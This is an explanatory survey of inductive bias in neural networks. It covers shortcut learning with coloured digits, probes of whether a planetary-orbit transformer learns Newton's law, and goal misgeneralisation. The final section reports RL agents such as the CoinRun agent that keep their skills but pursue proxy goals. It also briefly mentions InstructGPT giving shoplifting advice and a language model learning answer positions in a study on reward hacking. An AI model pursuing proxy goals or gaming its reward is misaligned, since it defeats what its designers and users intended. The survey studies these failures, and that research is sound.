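The sender pays L once, but pays c for every example. Suppose rule A is short and rule B is longer but more accurate. Their totals are equal when L_A + c_A N = L_B + c_B N, which gives

N* = (L_B − L_A) / (c_A − c_B).

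Rule A is favoured with fewer than N* examples and rule B with more, because rule B's extra accuracy outweighs its extra length only above N*.

The following numbers are invented. A shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.21 excess bits per example, beyond the noise that no rule can remove. A robust rule, which also works outside the training distribution, takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.01. A third rule, which uses every cue in the training data, including unreliable ones, takes 6,100 bits and leaves none.

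| Examples | Shortcut rule | Robust rule | Rule using every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **310** | 1,110 | 6,100 |
| 5,000 | **1,150** | **1,150** | 6,100 |
| 50,000 | 10,600 | **1,600** | 6,100 |
| 500,000 | 105,100 | **6,100** | **6,100** |
| 1,000,000 | 210,100 | 11,100 | **6,100** |

The robust rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut rule but saves 0.20 bits per example, so the learner switches to it at 1,000 / 0.20 = 5,000 examples. The rule that uses every cue takes another 5,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.01 bits per example, so the learner switches to that rule at 5,000 / 0.01 = 500,000 examples. The learner therefore prefers the robust rule between 5,000 and 500,000 examples.

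### Digits, colours and watermarks

The benchmark uses 32 × 32 pixel images of handwritten digits, which the network classifies as either below 5 or at least 5. The digit's shape is the robust feature. The digits are also coloured red or green and, in some experiments, a pattern of 32 binary pixels, called the watermark, runs down the right-hand edge of each image.

The images come from two environments. In one, high digits are red and low digits green, and in the other the colours are reversed. When one environment is more common, colour partly predicts the label. Each environment has its own bank of watermark patterns, so the watermark identifies an image's environment, but a network can only use this information if it memorises the patterns.

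One set-up had no watermark, and three-quarters of its images came from the same environment. Colour therefore predicted the label 75 per cent of the time, while shape predicted it perfectly. Because colour is simpler, the network should rely on it when data are scarce and switch to shape as data increase.

In another set-up the two environments were equally common, so colour alone predicted nothing. The team also flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random before choosing the colours, which limited a rule based on shape to 85 per cent accuracy and left about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. A network that memorised all 100 watermark patterns could do better by identifying the environment and reading the label from the colour, including the flipped labels. This rule would be perfect in training but would fail wherever the watermarks and colours no longer had the same meaning. It should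 overtake the shape rule only when there are many training examples.

To test these predictions, the team had to estimate L for each rule. They made special training sets in which only one feature predicted the label, by shuffling the others among the images, and measured how quickly a network learned from them. Their method, prequential coding, uses a network trained on the examples so far to predict the next label, and adds up the bits this costs beyond what the fully trained network would need:

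L ≈ Σ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here pᵢ is the prediction of the network trained on the examples before number *i*, and p_N is the final network's prediction. For example, if a network guesses the first 100 labels at random, at 1 bit each, and gets every later label right, its rule is about 100 bits long. Training a new network for every example would take too long, so the team retrained only at rapidly increasing training set sizes.

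By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network can learn from few examples. The team measured each feature separately, and then predicted the amount of data at which one feature would replace another when both were present. This prediction could have been wrong, which makes the explanation more than the circular claim that a network relies on colour because it learns colour easily.

They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on data sets of different sizes. They measured reliance on each feature in two ways. First, they tested the networks on images in which only that feature predicted the label. Second, they shuffled the feature among ordinary test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. A larger fall means the network relied more on that feature, so they counted a switch at the data set size where the fall for one feature overtook the fall for the other.

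In both set-ups the networks switched features at about the predicted sizes, but gradually, whereas the code predicts a sudden change. The team then varied the task. Making colour less reliable made the switch to shape happen earlier. Adding watermark patterns, which lengthens the watermark rule, delayed the switch from shape to the watermark. The formula for N* implies both effects, since less reliable colour increases the denominator and a longer watermark rule increases the numerator. Across all the variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The points also lay close to the line on which the two are equal, so the predictions were not all too large by the same factor, which a high correlation alone could not rule out.

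This is strong evidence that description length, measured in this way, predicts which feature these networks use. But the team changed only the task, not the learner, so they did not test whether a network with a different inductive bias would switch at a different size. Their measure implies that it should, because the length of a rule depends on the network learning it.

### When more data help and when they hurt

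In the invented example, a network trained on 1,000 examples and a network trained on a million both learn rules that fail elsewhere, but for different reasons. With 1,000 examples, the robust rule already fits the data better than the shortcut rule, and the network learns the shortcut only because it is shorter. The network's simplicity bias causes this failure, and more data of the same kind will fix it.

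With a million examples, the network learns the rule that uses every cue because that rule fits the training data best. The simplicity bias disfavours this rule and so delays the failure. The data cause the failure, as they did for the network that used surgeons' ink marks to diagnose skin lesions. More data of the same kind only increase reliance on the unreliable cues, so the designer has to change the data or stop adding to them. In the watermark experiment, reliance on shape did peak at an intermediate amount of data and then decline.

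The window does not always exist. If the robust rule in the example took 5,900 bits instead of 1,100, it would not beat the shortcut rule until 29,000 examples. The rule that uses every cue would overtake both at about 28,600, so the learner would never prefer the robust rule. But if the extra cues added no accuracy, the window would never close.

No amount of data will remove a shortcut that is shorter than the robust rule and just as accurate in training, because the denominator in the formula is zero. The positions of the stars and moons are a shortcut of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues observed that shortcuts rarely disappear when data sets grow. This may be one reason, since a larger collection of similar pictures contains the same regularities.

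Pretraining could move the window. The team suggests, but did not test, that a pretrained network already has some of the structure it needs for complex features, so the robust rule requires fewer extra bits and the network can favour it over the shortcut with less data. The same argument could apply to complex but unreliable features, in which case the window might also close earlier. For language models, researchers measure a similar property called extractability, which is how easily a model can detect a feature before fine-tuning.

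The window would be hard to find for a real task. The digits are real handwriting, but the team added the colours and watermarks and chose which rules to compare. Their calculation includes partly learned versions of each rule, such as one that uses only the coarse shapes of digits, but it assumes that different rules use separate features. In photographs, many features are partly predictive and overlap, and nobody can shuffle texture among images without changing anything else. A network might also use a feature that the researcher has not thought of.

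Real data contain something like the watermark. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes how the source, place and time of collection can leave traces that distinguish similar image data sets. If such traces also correlate with the labels, a network can use them as shortcuts.

### Effects of the training process

The two-part code compares finished rules and reflects training only through the measured lengths. Other researchers explain shortcuts by what happens during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) also used coloured digits in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, and found that networks learned colour quickly, while shape became dominant only later in training. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour. Description length could explain this increase if the noise makes shapes harder to learn but leaves colours easy to see.

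The results on batch size are harder to explain in this way. Smaller batches, which make the steps of SGD more random, reduced the network's reliance on colour, so the optimiser's settings affected which feature the network used on the same task. Predicting this would require measuring the length of each rule again for each batch size.

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the simple version of the account. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, but always used 16,384 examples. According to the formula, a more accurate shortcut should be harder to displace, because it leaves fewer bits unexplained.

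As expected, the smallest networks, with one layer, found the true rule less often when the shortcut was more reliable. The share of training runs that found it fell from 33 per cent when the shortcut was right half the time, and so useless, to 0 when it was right 90 per cent of the time. In larger networks with two layers, the same change raised the share from 0 to 77 per cent.

Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger networks first learn the shortcut so well that the examples it gets right have almost no further effect on the weights. The exceptions, which are the remaining 10 per cent, would then dominate training and push the networks towards the true rule. In these networks, the exceptions did produce about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples, gradient being the signal that changes the weights. But the ratio was about 9 even in the smallest networks, which never found the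 true rule, so a strong signal from the exceptions is not enough for a network to find it. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a different task, in which the shortcut competes with the true feature during training and eventually suppresses it. Whether learning a shortcut first helps or hinders a network may therefore depend on the task and the network's capacity.

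Chou and Hoang also counted a run as successful if it reached perfect accuracy on the exceptions at any check during training, even if its accuracy later fell. When they increased the penalty on large weights in the 90 per cent shortcut setting, 21 of 30 two-layer networks still found the true rule, but 15 of the 21 later fell back to performing much as if they used only the shortcut. The amount of data stayed the same throughout, so it alone cannot explain why these networks found the true rule and then lost it.

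## Planetary orbits: testing what a pretrained model extrapolates

Vafa and colleagues measure a pretrained model's inductive bias with what they call an inductive bias probe. They train the model further (fine-tune it) on a new task, using very few examples. These examples leave most of the answers open, so the way the model fills them in shows which rules it tends to follow.

Vafa's team start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learner suits some functions better than others. Their probe compares the model with a world model, an account of how the data arise that consists of a set of possible states and a mapping φ from each input to a state. For an agent that walks along a line, the input could be its list of moves and the state its current position. A data set is consistent with this world model if the outputs depend only on the position. The team generate 100 consistent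 data sets of 100 examples each, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each one and compare the copies' predictions for other inputs. They do not score accuracy, because more than one set of answers for those inputs may be consistent with the world model.

### Two scores and an oracle

When there are finitely many states and every output is 0 or 1, the probe gives two scores:

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

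D-IB = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here m is the model after fine-tuning, and the probabilities are taken over data sets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures how often it treats inputs in different states differently.

Suppose the agent starts at position 1 and can move right (R) or stay (S). The sequences R and RS both end at position 2, and RR and RRS both end at position 3. Four data sets cover every way of assigning an output of 0 or 1 to positions 2 and 3: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). For each sequence, the table shows four answers from each of three invented learners, one per data set.

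| What the learner goes by | R | RS | RR | RRS | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 1 | ½ |
| Last move | 0011 | 0101 | 0011 | 0101 | ½ | ¼ |
| Nothing (one answer for every input) | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that uses the last move always gives R and RR the same answer, although they end at different positions. It also always gives RS and RRS the same answer as each other. It gives different answers half the time for the other two pairs that end at different positions, so its D-IB is ¼.

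Even the ideal learner has a D-IB of only ½, because two positions receive the same output in half of the data sets. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The probe needs both scores, because a learner that gives the same answer for every input has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a nearly perfect D-IB.

Planets have continuous positions and speeds, so two inputs almost never share a state exactly. For this case the team use an oracle, a simple learner that has direct access to the true state. They fit it to the same small data sets and record how similar its predictions are for each pair of inputs:

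I(x, x′) = −E[ (m(x) − m(x′))² ]

E denotes the average over the data sets, and a value near zero means the predictions are similar. If the pretrained model extrapolates from the true state, its values should match the oracle's, so a plot of one against the other should follow the diagonal.

### From orbits to forces

In the main experiment, the team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets. Kepler could predict planetary positions from the fact that orbits are ellipses, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the forces, so it applies to other problems. The experiment tests whether a model that predicts orbits well also extrapolates according to Newton's law.

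The training data were 10 million simulated sequences, or 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads. Each sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets around one star, at intervals of a week or six months. The team turned positions into tokens by dividing each axis into 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its squared error was smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, by a factor of about 6,000 one step ahead and about 1,000 at 100 steps ahead.

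The probe gave a very different result. The team fine-tuned the model on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones, so the plot was far from the diagonal.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions were poor. For a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To look for a formula behind its predictions, they ran symbolic regression on five random samples of 1,000 predictions each. This method searches combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance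 between them.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When the team gave the same data to an oracle that copies the answers of the two most similar known states, symbolic regression found Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search method were good enough to find it.

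Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no simple law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model.

The failure did not depend on the large difference in mass between stars and planets. A model trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses did no better, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r). The team also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whole orbits with ten force values each, without saying the values were forces. Most of the language models' estimates were poor too, but stronger models have since replaced all three.

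### Positions with the same legal moves

The team also tested five kinds of network on the walk along a line, which they call a lattice, and on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares, and the networks read each game as a list of moves. After pretraining, at least 99 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. On the lattice, both scores were high when the line had few positions but fell as the team lengthened it to five, and the transformer did worst.

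The next table gives the Othello scores before and after pretraining. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on the new task of telling whether black or white has more tiles.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
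| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

Pretraining lowered D-IB in all five networks, so they became more likely to treat different boards alike. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards with the same legal next moves, since pretraining had only required them to predict moves. They therefore split the pairs of different boards by whether their legal moves matched. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the moves matched and 0.63 when they differed. The other networks showed the same pattern, both on these boards and on the lattice. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

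This result is more informative than the failure to find Newton's law because it identifies something the networks do prefer, and it also suggests a cause. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traced the training signal that leads an Othello transformer to represent each square. Squares that affect the next legal moves get a direct signal from the next prediction. Other squares get only an indirect signal, because they matter for later moves or because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game. As expected, the transformer represented these squares less accurately. Here the bias comes from the pretraining objective, which rewards a network for representing the board only as far as this helps it predict moves.

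If so, a different objective should produce a different bias. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second objective, predicting the transformer's own next internal state. This encourages the model to compress the past into a compact state. Adding this objective improved results on tests of world modelling and planning.

### Do the scores predict transfer?

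The claim that networks with better probe scores do better on new tasks is based on three Othello tasks: which player has more tiles, whether black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Vafa's team combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), whose correlations with accuracy were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96.

However, they give these correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, pretrained and untrained, gives almost the same sizes but with a minus sign, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. The untrained RNN strongly influences this result. Its nearly random answers give it a D-IB of 0.99 and a ratio of about 23, by far the highest, and it was the least accurate on the edge task.

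Taken by itself, R-IB correlates with accuracy at between 0.5 and 0.8, partly because pretraining raised both in most networks. But pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, while its accuracy on the first task rose from 75 to 96 per cent. The transformer must have learned something useful about the board during pretraining that the probe did not detect. The published correlations are therefore much weaker evidence that probe scores predict transfer than they appear.

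### Reading the state from a model's activations

Researchers more commonly look for a world model in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. They usually fit a linear formula that estimates the state from these numbers, then test it on new inputs. If the estimates are good, the network contains information about the state.

Vafa and colleagues object that activations may contain several descriptions of the state, and that a good readout does not show which one the model uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. In Othello, earlier work found that a linear readout works differently for "black or white" than for "mine or the opponent's". The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two inputs are in the same state.

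Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that a network can contain information it barely uses. They trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, and a linear readout recovered the pendulum's energy almost perfectly from the network's activations. Replacing the energy value in the activations with the value from another swing had essentially no effect on the predicted next state. The same change strongly affected the output of an added readout trained to predict how far the pendulum would swing. The network did not need the energy for its original task because it already received the pendulum's full state.

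A linear readout and an inductive bias probe can therefore give different results and both be correct. A model's activations may encode the force on a planet even if the model doesn't use it to predict the next position or to learn a new task.

### Changing the tokens and the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked which features of the set-up kept the model from learning Newton's law. They first examined the tokens. A transformer starts with unrelated random codes for all 7,000 bins on an axis, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the model that Vafa's team released, a linear readout of these codes explained only about 86 per cent of the variation in position, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points.

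Using fewer bins gave a better map, and feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers made a map unnecessary. But with plain numbers, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model more robust. With the right amount of noise, models using plain numbers predicted orbits better than those using tokens.

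Newton's law still did not appear until the team shortened the context, the number of past positions the model can see. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a model given only two positions mainly has to compute the acceleration.

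| Context length | Variation explained in force | Variation explained in shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 positions | about 90% | 99.8% |

With a long context, the transformer seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler would have done. It predicted orbits more accurately than the short-context model, so an engineer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen it.

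This is good evidence that design choices affect which description of an orbit a network develops, because Liu and colleagues changed the context length while training on the same kind of orbits. But a short context restricts what the model can use, and doesn't just make it prefer some rules over others. They also relied on linear readouts and did not fine-tune the models on new tasks, so they have not shown that the short-context model would pass the inductive bias probe. They only speculate that it would do better out of distribution.

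The remedy may not work in the original experiment either. All of Liu's orbits had the same central mass, so a planet's position determined its acceleration. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied from half to five times the Sun's. A model could not infer the mass from two positions and would need at least a third to estimate how sharply the path bends.

The result also does not contradict the original claim. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked only whether models had so far moved from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

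### The pretrained model or the fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes the model that the probe is meant to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this change caused the failure. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested force estimates on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution. Estimates from a linear readout of the unchanged pretrained model had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.05 when they fine-tuned all the weights to predict the force, and 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

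The pretrained model's activations contained the planet's speed and its distance from the star, and fine-tuning made both harder to read from them. Internò's team blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They argue that the model could fit such data without retaining the general physics it had learned.

This may well explain the poor force vectors for our solar system, where all the planets orbit the same star. It does not explain the five strange force laws, because for those Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The linear readout also seems to have been trained on a wider range of systems than the fine-tuned model, so the two may differ in data as well as method.

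Symbolic regression on the readout's estimates did not recover Newton's law exactly either. It gave a 1/r² term without the masses, plus a leftover sine term. For Venus, the correlation between the estimated and true force fell to about 0.4. The pretrained model therefore contained a good deal of information about force, but this is weaker than having learned the law.

The probe's scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, so they are not a fixed property of the pretrained weights. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples for the Othello transformer from 10 to 500, R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The number of training steps made little difference for this network.

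Even so, the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on facts about the relative positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities within the same part of the world, and tested it on combinations of cities from different parts. The models had almost the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had a much smaller effect.

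To test whether the internal representations caused the difference, Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's representations. The poor models' accuracy on the new combinations rose from about 7 to about 28 per cent, whereas imitating the good model's outputs gave no improvement. A fine-tuning test can therefore reveal something about a pretrained model that performance on its original task does not.

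But they also found that ordinary fine-tuning can hide poor initial representations. Most models learned the angle task well for cities in the same part of the world, and those with poor representations did so by reshaping them. When Yang and Park limited how quickly the representations could change, only models that started with good ones could learn even this part of the task well.

How to interpret a failed probe therefore depends on whether fine-tuning counts as part of the learner. Vafa and colleagues include it by defining a foundation model as a procedure that takes a data set and returns a prediction rule. By that definition, the probe does measure the learner's inductive bias, which is the bias that matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model in the same way. A failed probe does not show that the pretrained model contains no physics. Repeating the orbit probe with stars of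 many masses, and with limits on how much fine-tuning can change the representations, would help show how much of the failure comes from pretraining.

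## CoinRun and maze agents that pursue the wrong goal

A reinforcement learning agent can fail in a new environment in two ways. In a capability failure, it gets stuck or acts at random. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that mostly earned the same reward in training as the goal its designer intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and argued that it depends mostly on inductive bias.

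In the new environment, these agents score badly on the same reward that trained them. This distinguishes the problem from a badly chosen reward, where an agent scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

### Four games

Langosco's team adapted games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. Each agent was a convolutional network that took the screen image as input and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method. Training normally covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps.

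In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In slides about the work, they compare this with a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by distorting the image contrast.

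The second game is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the team put it in random places, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

In both games the agent followed a position instead of an object. To remove position as a cue, the team trained another maze agent to find a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent mostly generalised by colour rather than shape, a preference that later researchers examined with many more random seeds. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow objects.

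In the last game, Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels reversed this ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, delaying its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

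*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis, reports similar behaviour in Heist, the Procgen game on which Keys and Chests is based. The agent had learned to collect up to three keys in a fixed order to open the locks between it and a gem. In a test without locks, each key and the gem sat in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It still took the blue key first, as in training, 93 per cent of the time.

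### How much contrary evidence the agents need

Langosco's team also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random coins in just 2 per cent of the levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin at test, and larger shares reduced this behaviour further. Running right still earned the full reward in the other 98 per cent, so an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2 per cent of its possible reward. The preference for running right determined which policy the agents learned when both earned the same reward, but a small difference in reward overcame most of that preference. Similarly, the networks trained on coloured digits needed less data to stop relying on colour when colour was less reliable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that could give such rare levels more weight.

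Because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, the team calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than that, so they had not learned to ignore it entirely.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, did not find this slight attraction when they repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, either of which might explain the difference. Their agents also learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training in which the coin's position varied only within the last fifth.

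The maze agents were harder to correct. Langosco's team placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner and trained agents with regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they still relied on position until the region was quite large. Inductive bias may still have acted only as a tie-breaker between policies that scored about equally in training. A mouse that ran to the exact corner would often miss the cheese in training, but one that headed for the top right and turned towards the cheese once it was close would do well.

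### When does an agent have a goal?

Saying that an agent "pursues" the corner implies more than that it ends up there. Langosco and colleagues made the distinction precise with a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device is a fixed mapping from inputs to actions, and an agent is something that optimises a goal. For a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, the two descriptions give the probabilities

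p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d.

p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, p(τ | d) is the same probability for a device d, and η is the prior weight given to each goal or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average over its trajectories. The goals that best explain those trajectories are candidates for the goal the policy is pursuing.

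The definition was tested on a 20 × 20 grid in which every accessible square was a possible goal. The devices could detect only whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and they chose each move on that basis. A single goal square can explain every step of a long direct route, which is hard for such a simple device to do. In the table, a smaller number means a better explanation.

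| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy goes to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders unless it meets the one route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four trajectories correctly, but the team scripted them instead of taking them from trained agents, and wrote the one in the second row to imitate the maze agent. The CoinRun agent might be harder to classify, because "always move right" is about the simplest possible device, and a calculation for CoinRun could give the device a higher probability than the goal-seeker. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that a useful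 prior over goals is hard to define.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition also leaves open what counts as low reward. A more basic difficulty is that any policy maximises some reward if the reward can be tailored to it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this by allowing goals to be defined over variables other than the agent's own actions, such as the states it reaches. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. An explanation by inductive bias does not need the concept, since a learner can be biased towards one policy over another whether or not either is goal-directed.

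### A broader definition

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, not just reinforcement learning agents. It occurs when a system's behaviour in a new setting fits some other goal and not the intended one, even though the system is still capable of the intended task. They count a system as capable if it would need only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

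Langosco's definition omits the requirement about the intended goal, but that requirement matters for CoinRun. The agent may run past a coin in mid-level because it does not recognise coins away from the end wall. If brief retraining could not fix that, Shah's team would call it a capability failure. Distinguishing a wrong goal from poor perception therefore requires training the agent further, not just observing it at test time.

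Shah's team trained an agent in a three-dimensional world to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent followed it and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, although it could observe its own penalties. Turning the agent's view upside down caused only a capability failure, in which it got stuck near the top of the map. A competent agent with the wrong goal can therefore do more damage than an incompetent one.

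In another example, agents on a small grid gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them, unless they had picked up a shield. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them and concentrated on shields. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had met levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

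The failure also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah's team gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which a computer requests the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, which has no unknowns, Gopher first requested the value of 6. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun, in which a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose answers by their position.

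Shah's team list one case as only a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so giving an informative answer earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. But its developers had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred harmful answers. If they did, the model learned what its training rewarded, and inductive bias isn't needed to explain the failure.

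### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates the return from each situation, with its actor, which chooses the moves. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

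Then the team made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor seeking the highest estimates would have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Apparently, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned the goal of reaching the coin.

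The team concluded that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. Both trained on the same levels and rewards, in which the coin, the wall and the right-hand side always went together. They still learned different proxies, so something other than the training experience must explain the difference.

However, the actor and the critic were learning different tasks. The critic predicts the return, and in training the wall was a good sign that 10 points were close. The actor chooses moves, and moving right was usually best wherever the agent stood, so the wall was of little use to it. Each could have learned its proxy because that proxy suited its task, even if both had the same inductive bias. The region beyond the wall did not exist in training, so neither had learned anything about it.

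Later work supports this reading. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor and the critic separate networks and measured what information each network extracted. For PPO agents on Procgen games, they compared the results with those for a single shared network:

| Information about | Actor's network | Critic's network |
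|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |

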